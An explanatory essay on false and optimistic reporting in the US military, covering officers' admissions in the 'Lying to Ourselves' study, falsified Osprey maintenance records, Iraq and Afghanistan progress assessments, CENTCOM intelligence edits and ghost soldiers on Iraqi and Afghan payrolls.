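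*Stifled Innovation* (Wong, 2002) compared the time needed to meet training requirements with the time available. Weekends, holidays and similar breaks took up 109 days of the year, which left 256 for training. The requirements added up to 297 ten-hour days, 41 more than commanders had.

Of the 297 days, 254 were for training tied to the unit's mission and 43 were for everything else, such as classes on equal opportunity. The chief of staff had in mind halving the 43, which would still have left commanders about 20 days short. Abolishing all 43 would have given each commander two free days a year for training of his own choice.

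These figures are estimates, based partly on the judgement of former battalion commanders. A company could in principle have fitted everything in by training for 11.6 hours on each of the 256 days. But 256 was a high count because it did not exclude four-day weekends, and the Army's planning goal was 242 days.

In interviews, more than 180 company commanders described how they coped with the overcrowded training calendar. They usually cut training unrelated to combat, because its absence was less noticeable. One suggested cancelling the class and telling soldiers to take out the tag that lists the Army's values and "live by this and you will be okay". According to Wong, superiors tacitly accepted such cuts. He worried mainly that the crowded calendar stifled young officers' initiative. Thirteen years later, he and Stephen Gerras, another retired officer teaching at the Army War College, examined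 what commanders reported about the training they had skipped.

### What officers admitted

For *Lying to Ourselves* (2015), Wong and Gerras spoke with scores of officers, including captains at two Army posts, majors at a third, and former battalion and brigade commanders. They also spoke with staff officers and civilians at the Pentagon. The discussions often began with denials, and one captain insisted he had never given a false report. After about 20 minutes, officers started to mention "fudging", "massaging" or "checking the box", and then the admissions came more easily.

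One captain described squads of nine whose members each had to complete 15-minute online courses, with too few computers to go around. The squad would pick its "smartest dude", who took the course nine times and printed nine certificates. Another unit was deployed when it had to give its quarterly training on preventing sexual assault. Its headquarters told the platoons to gather round their radios, said "Don't touch girls", and counted the training as done.

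Army rules also required officers to hold a face-to-face counselling session within 30 days with each subordinate they rated, and another every quarter. Three people had to sign a form confirming the sessions. Wong and Gerras reported that most of the quarterly sessions never happened, and that officers made up dates for them, taking care to avoid weekends. They estimated that tens of thousands of these forms were untruthful each year.

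Some false reports could have had more serious consequences. A captain reported for months that 90 percent of his vehicles were ready, although he believed they would all break down if he had to move them the next day. He thought this was harmless because the number only filled a box on a slide. But a planner who believed it could have counted on vehicles that didn't work.

Officers also made false reports in war zones. In Iraq, a colonel's unit had to inspect 150 polling stations and complete an elaborate spreadsheet to prove it. He thought the inspections were impossible. "We gave them what they wanted," he said. Units also had to make a PowerPoint "storyboard" about every clash with the enemy. One officer, who had four hours between missions, began pasting in old storyboards about similar incidents. Others avoided the work by not reporting the clash at all, which is suppression even if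 they only wanted to save time.

In the most serious example, a roadside bomb injured a platoon leader and the lieutenant who was about to replace him. The Army required an assessment of both men for possible brain injury. Their captain falsified one man's distance from the explosion to prevent an evacuation, because he feared that his soldiers would die without a leader. In doing so, he risked the health of an officer who might have needed treatment.

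Many of the people who received such reports knew they were unreliable. Asked whether units sent in inaccurate data, one Pentagon staff officer replied, "Sure, I used to do it when I was down there." A colonel recalled that his brigade's weekly report was due on Friday, the battalions' on Thursday and the companies' on Wednesday, so the companies had to describe events that hadn't happened yet.

Wong and Gerras called this "mutually agreed deception". A superior who knows that every unit will claim 100 percent may not be fooled, but he can't tell which units did the training. The Army also used such figures to answer questions from Congress, whose members were less familiar with how units produced them.

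The study can't show how many officers lie or how often. Wong and Gerras did not draw a representative sample, count how many participants admitted to false reporting, or check the stories against unit records. Their claim that most Army officers "routinely lie" therefore goes further than their evidence. The discussions are better evidence of how officers falsify reports and how they justify it. The participants had little to gain by confessing, and senders and recipients of reports described the same practices. The Army War College's 1970 study also found widespread complaints about false reporting.

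Some support also comes from outside the discussions. In 2012, the Army's inspector general visited 16 locations where companies were preparing for deployment and found none where they could complete every mandatory task. Any report of full compliance from these companies would therefore have been false, but the finding doesn't show that they all made one. A commander could honestly have reported 85 percent. Officers told Wong and Gerras that this was risky, because the other commanders would all claim 100 percent and the honest one would look like a failure. "We're all kind of vultures," one said of how officers treat a colleague who admits to falling short.

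### Ethical fading

Wong and Gerras used ethical fading, a concept from research on behaviour and ethics, to explain why honest people sign false forms. In ethical fading, people stop noticing the moral side of a decision, so a choice between truth and falsehood looks like paperwork.

Repetition is one cause of false reporting. An officer may feel uneasy the first time he confirms a counselling session that never took place, or ticks a box to say he has read an 1,800-word policy on computer use when he hasn't. After many such forms, he sees his signature as a way to get through the bureaucracy. Euphemisms also make false reporting easier, since "prioritizing" or "accepting prudent risk" sounds like good leadership.

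Distance also makes lying easier. Most officers would hate to tell a commander to his face that their unit had completed its chemical weapons training when it hadn't, but ticking a box on a checklist is easier. Lying is easier still when they can't imagine anyone using the information. One officer who had made hundreds of storyboards supposed that they ended up in "magic storyboard heaven".

Officers who still have doubts about a false report can rationalise it. The most common excuse was that the requirement was stupid and didn't deserve an honest answer. Officers also said they had lied for the mission or for their soldiers. One unit, for example, misstated what it needed money for so that it could get hot showers. A captain doubted that good motives made much difference. Good motives can also hide self-interest, since an officer who reports full compliance to spare his soldiers a dull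 class also protects his own appraisal.

Ethical fading would explain why officers bristled at the word "lying" but seemed untroubled by examples of it. However, the discussions fit a simpler explanation about as well, which is that officers may knowingly lie because they expect no punishment. People who spend 20 minutes avoiding a subject probably know there is something wrong with it. Both explanations could apply to the same officer on different forms.

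Officers have to decide for themselves which lies are harmless, and they disagree. Some thought it acceptable not to report that a soldier had accidentally fired a weapon if nobody was hurt. Others, particularly in combat units, considered such an accident a serious breach of discipline that they had to report.

Wong and Gerras wanted senior officers to admit to the problem, including their own part in it. They also proposed that a central authority review the total burden of requirements, that the Army check minor matters by sampling or audit instead of by signature, and that leaders learn to accept reports of 85 percent compliance.

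### How a unit gets its readiness rating

A readiness report is a unit's periodic rating of its people, equipment and training for its wartime task. The overall rating runs from C-1, for a unit that can carry out its full wartime mission, down to C-4, for one that first needs more resources or training. A separate rating, C-5, covers units that are not ready because of a planned change such as a reorganisation.

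The rating combines people, equipment on hand, the condition of that equipment, and training. The first three are mostly measured as percentages, such as the share of a unit's trucks that work. The training rating traditionally depended much more on the commander's judgement, although the Army has since introduced objective training standards.

The overall rating normally equals the lowest of the four, so a battalion with all its soldiers but few working trucks gets a low rating. But the commander may raise or lower the overall rating if he explains why. He separately judges whether the unit can perform each of its main wartime tasks, answering "yes", "qualified yes" or "no".

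The DoD Office of Inspector General's *MV-22 Squadrons Could Improve Reporting of Mission Capability Rates and Readiness* (2013) examined six squadrons that flew the Osprey, a Marine Corps transport aircraft. It found that commanders in five of them had used faulty inventories and work orders to calculate the share of aircraft able to fly missions. According to Marine Corps Times (2015), 199 of 265 readiness reports misrecorded the condition of the aircraft, and 127 gave incomplete information about whether the squadron could do its main job. In one case, mechanics replaced a dead battery in an aircraft they had listed as fully ready for the previous two weeks.

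According to Breaking Defense's *Marines Brush Off DoD IG Criticisms Of V-22 Readiness Reporting* (2013), the Marine Corps replied that it had sent out Ospreys with combat-ready crews for six years. That doesn't answer the criticism, because a squadron can fly successfully and still misreport its readiness. Defense Daily's *U.S. Marine Aviation Commanders Failing To Report Accurate Readiness Rates* covered a separate review, in which the inspector general found that nine of ten Marine squadron commanders had misreported how many aircraft were ready for combat. When errors are this common, confusing rules or poor training may be as much to blame as fear of a bad rating, so the errors don't prove dishonesty.

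Commanders have reason to fear a low readiness rating, because it invites questions from the superior who writes their appraisals and makes that superior's own command look worse. A low rating can help a unit by showing that it needs spare parts or people, so a commander might sometimes be tempted to rate his unit too low. But the parts may not arrive until his successor has taken over, while the rating can count against him immediately.

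### The Osprey squadron's maintenance records

The Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. In 2000, the Marine Corps had one Osprey squadron, at New River in North Carolina. The Pentagon was due to decide that December whether to begin full production in the $40 billion programme.

The Marine Corps required its Ospreys to be fully ready for their missions 75 percent of the time. In August 2000, the Department of Defense's inspector general warned that the department had not provided enough money for maintenance and supplies to reach that rate. According to Time, a review released by the Pentagon's chief tester in November found that the aircraft were fully ready 20 percent of the time.

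On 21 November, Brigadier General James Amos e-mailed the head of Marine aviation that only 26.7 percent of the Ospreys had been able to fly missions in the first part of the month. According to CBS News, which obtained the e-mail, he called the numbers a "bad story" and said they should be "close-held". Nine days later, he told a briefing that the rate had averaged 73.2 percent for the first 13 days of November. CBS News' *Osprey Officer Backs Out* describes handwritten logs that recorded a rate of 38 percent. Different definitions might explain part of the gap, because an aircraft can be fit for some missions but not others, but the figure given to the public was by far the highest of the three.

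An Osprey crash in April had killed 19 Marines, and another on 11 December killed four. The Marines grounded the aircraft and postponed the production decision. Soon afterwards, someone secretly recorded the squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Odin Fred Leberman, telling his Marines that they needed to "lie or manipulate the data" because "this program is in jeopardy".

The tape reached the Navy secretary's office on 12 January 2001, with an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be a mechanic in the squadron. Burns (2001) reported in *Officials* that Leberman admitted to his immediate superior the next day that he had done essentially what was on the tape. Leberman later said publicly that his remarks had been taken out of context. The Marine Corps' inspector general began an investigation, but the commandant passed it to the Pentagon's inspector general to avoid any appearance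 of bias.

Pentagon investigators held 700 interviews and examined 3,000 maintenance documents, according to CBS News' *More Bad News For The Osprey*. They concluded that Leberman falsified records because he felt pressure from his superiors, but found no evidence that anyone above him had ordered or suggested it. Some officers under him knew about the falsification and did nothing.

News On 6's *INVESTIGATION finds Osprey commander falsified aircraft records* (2001) reported that the investigators dated the falsification from 20 December 2000 to 11 January 2001. That was too late to have caused either crash. The Ospreys were also grounded throughout those three weeks, so crews were not flying missions relying on the false records. But the mechanic wrote in the letter that the practice had gone on for more than two years, and falsification that began in December can't explain the conflicting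 figures from November.

Eight officers faced charges and, according to AIN (2007), chose hearings before a Marine general over formal trials. The general found Leberman guilty of dereliction of duty and conduct unbecoming an officer but cleared him of making false statements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Marines Found Guilty of Misconduct in Osprey Case* (2001). He also found Leberman's immediate superior guilty of dereliction for failing to keep the records accurate. Both received letters of reprimand, and the other six officers were cleared.

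This was falsification regardless of the legal verdict, and Leberman himself used the word "lie". The squadron had no exception allowing it to list broken aircraft as ready. If the Marines had openly accepted a lower readiness rate until support funding arrived, he would have had less reason to invent a higher one.

### Expired certificates before the 2017 collisions

When a naval forum republished Wong and Gerras's study, its editors noted that the problem was not limited to one service. However, the records in the Navy's best-known readiness failure were largely accurate.

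On 17 June 2017, the destroyer *Fitzgerald* collided with a container ship off Japan, and on 21 August the destroyer *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker near Singapore. Seventeen sailors died in the two accidents. Both destroyers were based in Japan, where the Navy kept ships close to possible trouble but struggled to find time to train their crews.

Crews must renew certificates in skills such as seamanship and air warfare. In May 2015, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the schedules of cruisers and destroyers based in Japan included no dedicated training periods. By June 2017, 37 percent of these crews' certificates had expired, more than five times the share in 2015.

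More than two-thirds of the lapsed certificates were at least five months out of date, according to Navy Times (2017). CNN (2017) reported that eight of the 11 ships had expired certificates for seamanship, air warfare and undersea warfare. KJRH reported that the most common explanation was the operating schedule. After the 2015 warning, the Navy planned to add training time, but it hadn't done so when the ships collided.

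USNI News' *Readiness of U.S. Ships in Japan Focus of USS John S. McCain* (2017) noted that the auditors had relied on the Navy's own data, which also showed a growing number of maintenance waivers. The Navy had a formal programme that let ships sail with expired certificates if officers assessed the risk and planned how to manage it. After the collisions, Admiral Scott Swift, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, put the programme under his direct supervision.

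A crew could admit that its certificate had lapsed and still get permission to sail, so on this evidence the expired certificates did not involve lying. But an exception stops working as a warning when superiors grant it repeatedly. The waivers could also have been misleading if officers promised precautions in their risk plans that the crews never took. The certificate figures don't show whether that happened.

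They also do not establish what caused the collisions. A crew with an expired certificate has not recently proved a skill but may still have it. The Navy had been told two years earlier about the lack of training time, so better reporting alone would probably not have fixed the problem.

### Audits in 2025 and 2026

The Navy still lacks reliable information about its crews. In *Military Readiness*, Maurer (2026) told a Senate subcommittee in March that auditors had found problems in 2024 with the Navy's crew data, which kept it from knowing how short it was of skilled and experienced sailors. By February 2026, the Navy had not yet acted on the auditors' recommendations. Officials had also said that the Navy did not track how many sailors assigned to a ship were unavailable because of illness or temporary work elsewhere. A ship can therefore have enough sailors assigned but too few on board,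 even if no one has falsified a report.

The Air Force has a similar difficulty with aircraft repairs. Legis1, a site that covers legislation, reported that delays at the Air Force's main maintenance depots had grown considerably since 2019, but that its own reports did not show their full scale because it measured delays against a target date for completing each aircraft.

Other figures suggest that inflated reporting has limits. Maurer reported that the Army's Chinook helicopter missed its goal for mission-ready aircraft every year from 2015 to 2024. The Air Force's C-130J transport met its goal once in those ten years, and the B-2 bomber four times. If units had been freely adjusting their numbers to reach the goals, these aircraft should have met them much more often. The reported rates may still be somewhat too high, but the services do send bad news up the chain.

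The Pentagon released the results of its eighth annual audit on 18 December 2025, and for the eighth time the auditors could not give an opinion on its accounts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). This means that the auditors could not get enough evidence to judge whether the accounts were right, not that they found fraud.

A captain who spoke to Wong and Gerras had joked about what an audit of the Army would find. He thought the Army would probably have most of the equipment on its lists, but some of it might be useless. His own unit counted one component, which had a serial number, as a whole antenna. An auditor who only matched serial numbers to the list would have found nothing wrong.

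## Optimistic progress reports from Iraq and Afghanistan

American troops fought in Afghanistan from 2001 to 2021 and in Iraq from 2003 to 2011, and they returned to Iraq in 2014 to help its army fight the militant group Islamic State. In both countries, senior officers often gave Congress and the public a more hopeful account than later events supported. Critics accused them of reporting false data, selecting true data that made the war look good, and sounding confident in public while doubting in private. These charges need different evidence, because a general can mislead Congress with accurate figures or pass on a false figure in good faith.

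### Measuring progress without a front line

As in Vietnam, commanders had no front line to follow, so they counted attacks, roadside bombs, newly trained local soldiers and districts under government control. Many of these figures could mean opposite things. If attacks in a valley double just after an American battalion arrives, the insurgents may be getting stronger, or the battalion may have gone looking for them in places where they had been left alone. If the attacks then stop, the insurgents may have lost, or they may control the valley so completely that they have nobody left to attack.

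Short tours made the figures harder to interpret. Army battalions usually stayed for about a year and Marine battalions for about seven months. Suppose a new commander rates the security of his district from 1 to 5. He notices everything wrong with it and gives it a 2. By the time he leaves, his soldiers have built a police station and opened a road, and he gives it a 4. His successor, who built neither, gives the same district a 2. If this pattern repeats for five tours, headquarters receives five reports of improvement even though the district has not improved.

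This can happen without any of the five commanders lying, but each knows that his appraisal will cover only his own tour. Michael Flynn, a general who had run military intelligence in Afghanistan, later told government interviewers that departing commanders always said they had accomplished their mission, and that their successors then found the area in a mess.

Analysts moved on quickly too. In 2006, the Defense Intelligence Agency had fewer than ten analysts with more than two years' experience studying the Iraqi insurgency, according to the Iraq Study Group, a bipartisan panel that reviewed the war at the urging of Congress.

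### One day of violence in Iraq

The panel also examined how the military counted violence. For one day in July 2006, the official count was 93 attacks or significant acts of violence, but a careful review of that day's reports found 1,100 acts of violence, so the official figure covered about one in twelve. CBS News' *Iraq Study Group Says Military Understates Violence* (2006) quoted a trade magazine that described this as undercounting by "more than 1000 percent".

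Most of the gap seems to have come from the rules for what to record. The murder of an Iraqi did not necessarily count as an attack. If analysts couldn't tell who was behind a sectarian attack, they left it out of the database. They also left out roadside bombs, rockets and mortar shells that hurt no Americans.

A headquarters that wanted to measure the danger to its own troops might have chosen similar rules. The resulting counts could have shown a reliable trend as long as the type of violence stayed the same. But in 2006 Iraqis were increasingly killing other Iraqis, and those were the killings the official count was most likely to miss, so a commander who relied on it could have overlooked much of a developing civil war.

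The Iraq Study Group complained that the military collected information "in a way that minimizes its discrepancy with policy goals". This criticism describes the rules' effect, and the panel offered no evidence that anyone had designed them to hide violence. The panel also checked only one day, and some of the 1,100 acts may have been too minor to count as "significant". Still, the comparison is good evidence that true data can mislead when the rules for collecting it leave out most of the bad news. The panel recommended changing the rules immediately.

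Grimmer assessments did reach Washington. A classified Defense Intelligence Agency study dated 3 August examined worsening security and the risk of civil war in Iraq, according to a press report republished by Global Policy Forum. Bush administration officials denied that Iraq was on the verge of civil war and said their strategy remained on course. Their confidence doesn't prove that they privately agreed with the agency. The agency had briefed several Senate committees on a draft, so it had not kept the bad news from Congress.

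### Central Command and Islamic State

Islamic State captured the Iraqi city of Mosul in June 2014, and American aircraft began bombing the group two months later. Central Command, the headquarters in Florida that runs American operations in the Middle East, was also helping to train the Iraqi army. Its intelligence staff had to assess that army as well as the enemy, which was unusual and meant that the analysts were indirectly grading their own commander's work.

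In May 2015, one of the analysts complained that the command's intelligence leaders were imposing a "false narrative" in which Iraqi forces were doing well and Islamic State was struggling. A second person made a similar complaint. The two accused Major General Steven Grove, the director of intelligence, and his civilian deputy, Gregory Ryckman, of rewriting reports to fit that narrative. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017) found that only two people had formally complained, not 50 analysts as was widely reported in the news, although many others supported parts of their account.

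The inspector general's staff interviewed 120 witnesses and searched about two million emails. They defined falsifying intelligence as writing or approving something known to be inaccurate, and they did not substantiate the charge that anyone had done this. Nobody could show them a report containing an invented fact. Several analysts who were unhappy with the editing rejected the word "falsified", and one preferred "watered down". The investigators also did not substantiate charges that the leaders had intentionally or systematically distorted intelligence, suppressed it, or delayed it for improper reasons.

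They did find edits that softened bad news. In one report, an editor changed Iraqi soldiers who "flee" to soldiers who "leave", and in another, "slow progress" became "deliberate progress". An analyst had written that Iraqi forces had lost control of a city, but in the final version they had "ceded the severely damaged city center" and repositioned troops nearby. Grove's defenders said that the editors wanted unemotional language that matched military doctrine. That might explain the removal of "flee", but it does less to explain the change from "slow" to "deliberate".

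To see whether such edits formed a pattern, the investigators compared the first and last versions of 140 randomly chosen reports. Over the whole period, they found no significant tendency in either direction in the individual edits. Between October 2014 and January 2015, more edits made Islamic State look weaker than made it look stronger, but the difference was significant only at the 87 percent level, just short of their 90 percent threshold.

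This comparison could detect editors' changes, but not whether an analyst had softened his first draft because he knew what his superiors would accept. The first complainant said that analysts had quickly learned what Ryckman wanted them to write. The comparison also couldn't show whether editors demanded more proof for bad news than for good, as some analysts claimed. According to the acting inspector general's testimony to Congress, *Statement of Glenn A. Fine* (2017), almost half of the analysts in the command's intelligence centre who gave investigators an opinion believed that someone was skewing intelligence in some way.

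A task force of three Republican congressmen had reached a harsher conclusion the year before. The House Joint Task Force (2016) compared the command's assessments of four campaigns in Iraq with those of other intelligence agencies and found that the command's were consistently more positive. The command's assessments were also typically more optimistic than events justified. Grove and his colleagues often relied on reports from troops working with the Iraqis, which they said the analysts had overlooked. Nobody the task force interviewed could recall an assessment becoming more pessimistic because of such a report.

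The task force had less evidence than the inspector general. It interviewed only a handful of analysts, and the Pentagon gave it only some of the documents it requested. But the two findings are compatible, because the task force mainly asked whether the assessments were too optimistic, while the inspector general mainly asked whether anyone had meant to distort them. Some officials outside the command also told the inspector general that the command's assessments leaned positive, though none thought them unreasonable. One senior intelligence officer said they tended to fall at the "most aspirational side of the spectrum". Grove may simply have trusted the troops in the field, but those troops were training and advising the Iraqi army, so they had their own reasons to see it improving.

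The command's public statements were more clearly misleading. In early 2015, General Lloyd Austin, its commander, told Congress that Islamic State was in a "defensive crouch". That spring, an official said the group was losing ground, a week before it captured the city of Ramadi. Intelligence leaders told the House Joint Task Force that Austin's phrase did not reflect their best assessment at the time, and they seemed not to know he had used it. Austin may have believed what he said, but he gave Congress a more confident view than his intelligence staff held. The command often issued such statements without consulting its intelligence staff or against their advice.

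Austin's successor, General Joseph Votel, responded to the inspector general's findings in a statement from CENTCOM (2017). He noted that the allegations were unsubstantiated and said the command was acting on the recommendations, which included telling analysts why their work had been changed and considering alternative explanations of the evidence.

### Lieutenant Colonel Davis in Afghanistan

In *Dereliction of Duty II*, Army Lieutenant Colonel Daniel Davis (2012) made a more sweeping charge, accusing senior officers of deceiving Congress and the public about Afghanistan. During a year there in 2010 and 2011, he had travelled more than 9,000 miles and spoken with over 250 soldiers, from privates to division commanders. He also sent members of Congress classified evidence that he could not publish.

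Davis mainly criticized General David Petraeus, who commanded the international coalition in Afghanistan. In March 2011, Petraeus told a Senate committee that the coalition had halted the Taliban's momentum in much of the country and reversed it in some important areas, but that the progress was "fragile and reversible". Davis objected that nobody could test these claims. In the Second World War, a general who claimed to have stopped a German advance was plainly wrong if German tanks kept coming. But there was no agreed measure of "momentum" in Afghanistan, and if things went badly, a commander could point out that he had called the gains fragile.

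Davis also cited figures from an organisation that advised aid agencies on security. It had counted 64 percent more insurgent attacks in 2010 than the year before, the highest annual growth it had recorded. It warned aid workers that official messages of improvement were meant to influence opinion in America and Europe. Commanders said attacks had risen because additional troops had entered Taliban strongholds and met resistance. Davis accepted that this would cause a temporary increase, but he argued that attacks should have dropped well before the summer of 2011 if the coalition was also killing thousands of insurgents and seizing their weapons.

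This argument is persuasive but not conclusive, because the Taliban could recruit new fighters or move to other districts. The same objection applies to the official account, as it did to the body count in Vietnam.

Afghan forces were supposed to take over the war, so claims about them mattered. In January 2011, Davis visited police in Kunar province who had reported a Taliban attack from a nearby mountain that morning. He asked their captain whether they usually went after the attackers. The captain laughed and said, "We don't go after them; that would be dangerous!"

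Davis found a more direct contrast between private doubt and public confidence in the Pech Valley, where American officers planned to close several bases that they thought were achieving little. When he asked whether Afghan troops could hold the valley after the closures, one officer replied, "Heck no." The following month, a coalition spokesman said that the closures were "testimony to our confidence" in the Afghan forces, which later failed to keep the valley secure. This doesn't prove that the spokesman was lying, because he and the officer were different people, but it does show that officers near the valley had a more accurate view of the Afghan forces than the public was given.

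Jonathan Schroden, an analyst at the research organisation CNA who had just helped redesign the coalition's assessments, replied to Davis in *Analyzing Afghanistan* (Armed Forces Journal, 2012). He thought Davis had mistaken a difference of opinion for deceit. Davis had apparently not visited Helmand, a province at the centre of the campaign, and much of his data was about a year old. Schroden added that he had presented his own findings to Petraeus's successor, General John Allen, and that Allen had not censored them.

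Schroden also argued that armies expect generals to be optimists, and that generals owe the plain truth to civilian leaders but not necessarily to the public. This is a reasonable defence of a speech to the troops, but not of Petraeus's testimony, because the senators he addressed were civilian leaders who had to decide whether to keep paying for the war.

When PBS NewsHour (2012) asked Davis how he could distinguish deception from a "can-do" attitude, he said that optimism would have been understandable in the early years, but that officers had been praising the progress of Afghan forces in much the same words since 2004. His answer shows that they should have known better by then, but not that they did.

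The Pentagon disagreed with Davis's picture of the war but did not suggest punishing him, according to The Express Tribune's *US paints false picture of Afghan war* (2012). An Army spokesman quoted by Common Dreams (2012) said that the Army took "the integrity of what we publish and what we say" very seriously, but declined to discuss Davis's specific claims.

### Changing ratings and missing figures

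The coalition had tried to measure Afghan units more systematically than Davis could. At first it graded each unit from 1 (able to operate on its own) to 4 (in existence but not yet able to do its job). In June 2010, the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction found that these grades were unreliable and had often overstated what units could do. The grades depended heavily on how many people and how much equipment a unit had, which were poor indicators of whether it would fight.

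By then the coalition had started to introduce a new system whose top grade was "independent", which it later renamed "independent with advisors". The GAO reported in 2012 that this change was partly responsible for an increase in top-rated units. A unit could therefore move up without improving. The new definition may have been more realistic, since few Afghan units could manage without American help, but anyone comparing years needed to know that the grade had changed. The coalition replaced the system again in 2013, and in 2014 it classified the summary of the results.

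In January 2013, the coalition in Afghanistan reported that enemy attacks had fallen by 7 percent in 2012. The following month, after questions from the Associated Press, it admitted that they had not fallen. Officials said they had mistakenly left some attacks reported by Afghan forces out of the database. There is no good evidence that they lied, but the mistake supported what commanders were already saying, so commanders had little reason to look for it. In March, the coalition stopped publishing the number of attacks, arguing that it was a poor measure of progress.

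In 2019 the American military also stopped assessing how many districts the Afghan government controlled or influenced, saying that the assessments were of limited value to the commander's decisions. By its own estimates, the government's share had fallen from about 72 percent in November 2015 to about 54 percent in October 2018. The military had briefly withheld the district figures from the public in January 2018, which it blamed on a labelling error.

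District control was a crude measure, since a government that holds the main town may have no authority in the villages around it. But the military had used it while saying that the government would extend its control, and dropped it after several years of decline. If the military had kept assessing districts and withheld the results, officials would at least have had a record to check later.

### The Afghanistan Papers

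In December 2019, after a three-year legal fight for the records, *The Washington Post* published more than 2,000 pages of interview notes and transcripts as the Afghanistan Papers. The special inspector general's staff had interviewed over 400 people, including generals, diplomats and aid workers, to learn what had gone wrong. Many were far more critical of the war than officials had been in public. Douglas Lute, a retired general who had coordinated Afghanistan policy at the White House, said the government had not understood the country or known what it was doing.

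Bob Crowley, an Army colonel who had advised commanders in Kabul, made the most direct allegation about data. "Every data point was altered to present the best picture possible," he said. He may have meant that officers changed the numbers, which would be inflation, or that they chose and presented the numbers to look good. Comparing original figures with altered ones would settle the question, but the published interview doesn't include them.

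The Pentagon replied that it had never intended to mislead Congress or the public and that the interviewees had spoken with the benefit of hindsight. Hindsight is a problem with these interviews, since a person who called the war hopeless in 2015 may have believed in it in 2010. In addition, interviewers who ask what went wrong will mostly hear about failures.

The newspaper also published some documents written at the time, which are better evidence. In 2006, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld received two bleak assessments of Afghanistan, one from a retired general and one from a civilian adviser. That October, his speechwriters produced a paper full of encouraging statistics, including the number of Afghan women trained in poultry management and the increase in average road speeds. The statistics may all have been correct, but when Rumsfeld praised the paper and wanted to publicise it,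 he had already received much worse news about the war.

The evidence best supports the charge that officials selected good news by choosing favorable statistics and changing or abandoning measures. Private doubts that contradicted confident public statements are also well documented, although the doubters were often not the people making those statements. There is much less evidence that officers knowingly reported false data about progress, apart from the false troop numbers on Afghan payrolls.

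## Ghost soldiers in Iraqi and Afghan forces

A ghost soldier is a person on a force's rolls and payroll who does not serve or does not exist. Officers in the Iraqi and Afghan forces kept ghosts on the rolls mainly to steal their pay. Headquarters used the same rolls to count its troops, so the theft also inflated reported troop strength.

### Six hundred names and four hundred soldiers

Suppose a battalion has 600 soldiers on its rolls but only 400 in its barracks, and each earns $200 a month. Of the 200 missing soldiers, 60 never existed and 70 have died or deserted but remain on the rolls. The last 70 are real soldiers who live at home and let their commander keep half their pay in return for not having to turn up. The commander also takes the full pay of the first 130, so he collects $33,000 a month, or nearly $400,000 a year.

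A battalion commander who has 400 real soldiers and collects pay for ghost soldiers as well can't keep all the extra money. The pay clerk knows which names are false, the company commanders sign the attendance sheets, and the brigade commander may notice how few men are on parade. He has to give each of them a share or make them afraid to report him. The real soldiers can see the empty beds, but they would have to complain to the officers who are stealing.

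Each invented name is a falsification, and the total of 600 is inflated. Leaving a deserter on the rolls is easier than inventing a soldier, because the commander only has to say nothing, and the omission can pass for slow paperwork. He loses money whenever he reports a desertion, so he has little reason to ask for a replacement.

A planner at headquarters sees 600 soldiers in both the pay and food records because both come from the commander's roll. If he thinks a town needs 500 defenders, he may send this battalion, and at most 400 will arrive. The commander can't easily warn him without admitting to the theft.

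The United States had already encountered this fraud in South Vietnam, where officers drew pay for "ghost" soldiers and for "ornamental" ones, who existed but had usually bribed their way out of serving. According to Moïse, Westmoreland estimated that they might make up 10 percent of South Vietnam's forces on paper, while John Paul Vann, an American adviser, put the share at 20 percent. With an official strength of 643,000 at the end of 1967, that would have meant about 64,000 missing soldiers by Westmoreland's estimate and 129,000 by Vann's. Nobody could know the true share, which surely varied between units and years.

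### Iraq's 50,000 ghosts

Haider al-Abadi became Iraq's prime minister in September 2014, three months after Islamic State captured Mosul. On 30 November he told parliament that an investigation had found 50,000 ghost soldiers. The investigation began with a headcount on payday. This could detect invented soldiers, who couldn't appear in person, but it could miss many ghosts who were real men and left home only to collect their pay. If each ghost drew about $600 a month, 50,000 would have cost Iraq $360 million a year.

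The discovery came after Mosul had fallen. Local officials and officers later said that the city should have had nearly 25,000 soldiers and police but had 10,000 at most. Some of the missing men may have been on leave or fighting elsewhere, and Abadi's national total doesn't show how many ghost soldiers were on Mosul's rolls.

Ghost soldiers can't fully explain the defeat at Mosul, because by most accounts even 10,000 defenders would have outnumbered the attackers. The army had also sent tanks from Mosul to fight in another province, and many soldiers fled after their senior commanders left.

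### The Afghan pay system

A common estimate is that ghost personnel in Afghanistan cost $300 million a year. *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), gives this figure only for police "whose existence could not be verified". In 2015, SIGAR had described more than $300 million in annual police pay as based on partially verified data. Unverified police may still have been serving, so the figure is better read as the amount at risk than as the amount stolen. It also excludes the army.

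The American-led command that funded the Afghan forces introduced four automated systems to control their pay. One, the Afghan Personnel and Pay System, cost $64.8 million and went into full use at the defence ministry in October 2019. It was supposed to assign each soldier a single authorised position and match him to a biometric record, such as fingerprints. Units entered attendance each month, the software calculated the pay, and the defence and finance ministries sent the banks a list of people to pay.

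The contract required automatic links to the Afghan government's biometric database and its accounting system, but neither link was working when the government fell in August 2021. Defense Department officials admitted that the finance ministry could alter the payment lists without their knowledge as long as the total stayed the same. An official there could, for example, replace a soldier's account number with his own. American officials said that their Afghan counterparts had delayed the accounting link because it would have removed "the most productive corruption stream within the pay process".

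Soldiers without bank accounts received cash from "trusted agents", government employees who collected the money from a bank and handed it out. The Defense Department had no procedure for checking that soldiers received it. In some cases, the agents took half of a soldier's salary as "fees".

Even with every link in place, the system would have missed many ghosts, because a fingerprint record shows only that a man once enrolled. His own unit supplied the figures on whether he still came to work. In the hypothetical battalion, a biometric check would catch the 60 men who never existed but could miss the other 140.

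### What the auditors found in 2022

SIGAR's *DOD's Salary Payments to the Afghan Ministry of Defense* (2022) questioned $232 million of the American payments for the ministry's salaries from October 2018 to May 2021. The command had calculated $191.9 million of this outside the pay system, and the other $40.1 million exceeded what the system's monthly payroll reports supported.

In September 2019, the command paid $32.4 million to cover ten months of salaries for people who were not registered in the system, without establishing which claims were valid. Two months later it authorised another $87.8 million, which it calculated by multiplying an average payment by an estimated 180,000 personnel. Defense Department officials explained that the Afghans had not enrolled everyone by the deadline. The command based a third payment, of $3.1 million, on the ministry's list of 24,422 dead and disabled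 personnel. The officials acknowledged that relying on this list alone had exposed the payments to corruption.

From 2020, American law allowed the command to use new funds only for personnel enrolled in the system, but the command kept paying for some who were not. The Defense Department said it had used money from the previous year, but gave the auditors no documents to prove it.

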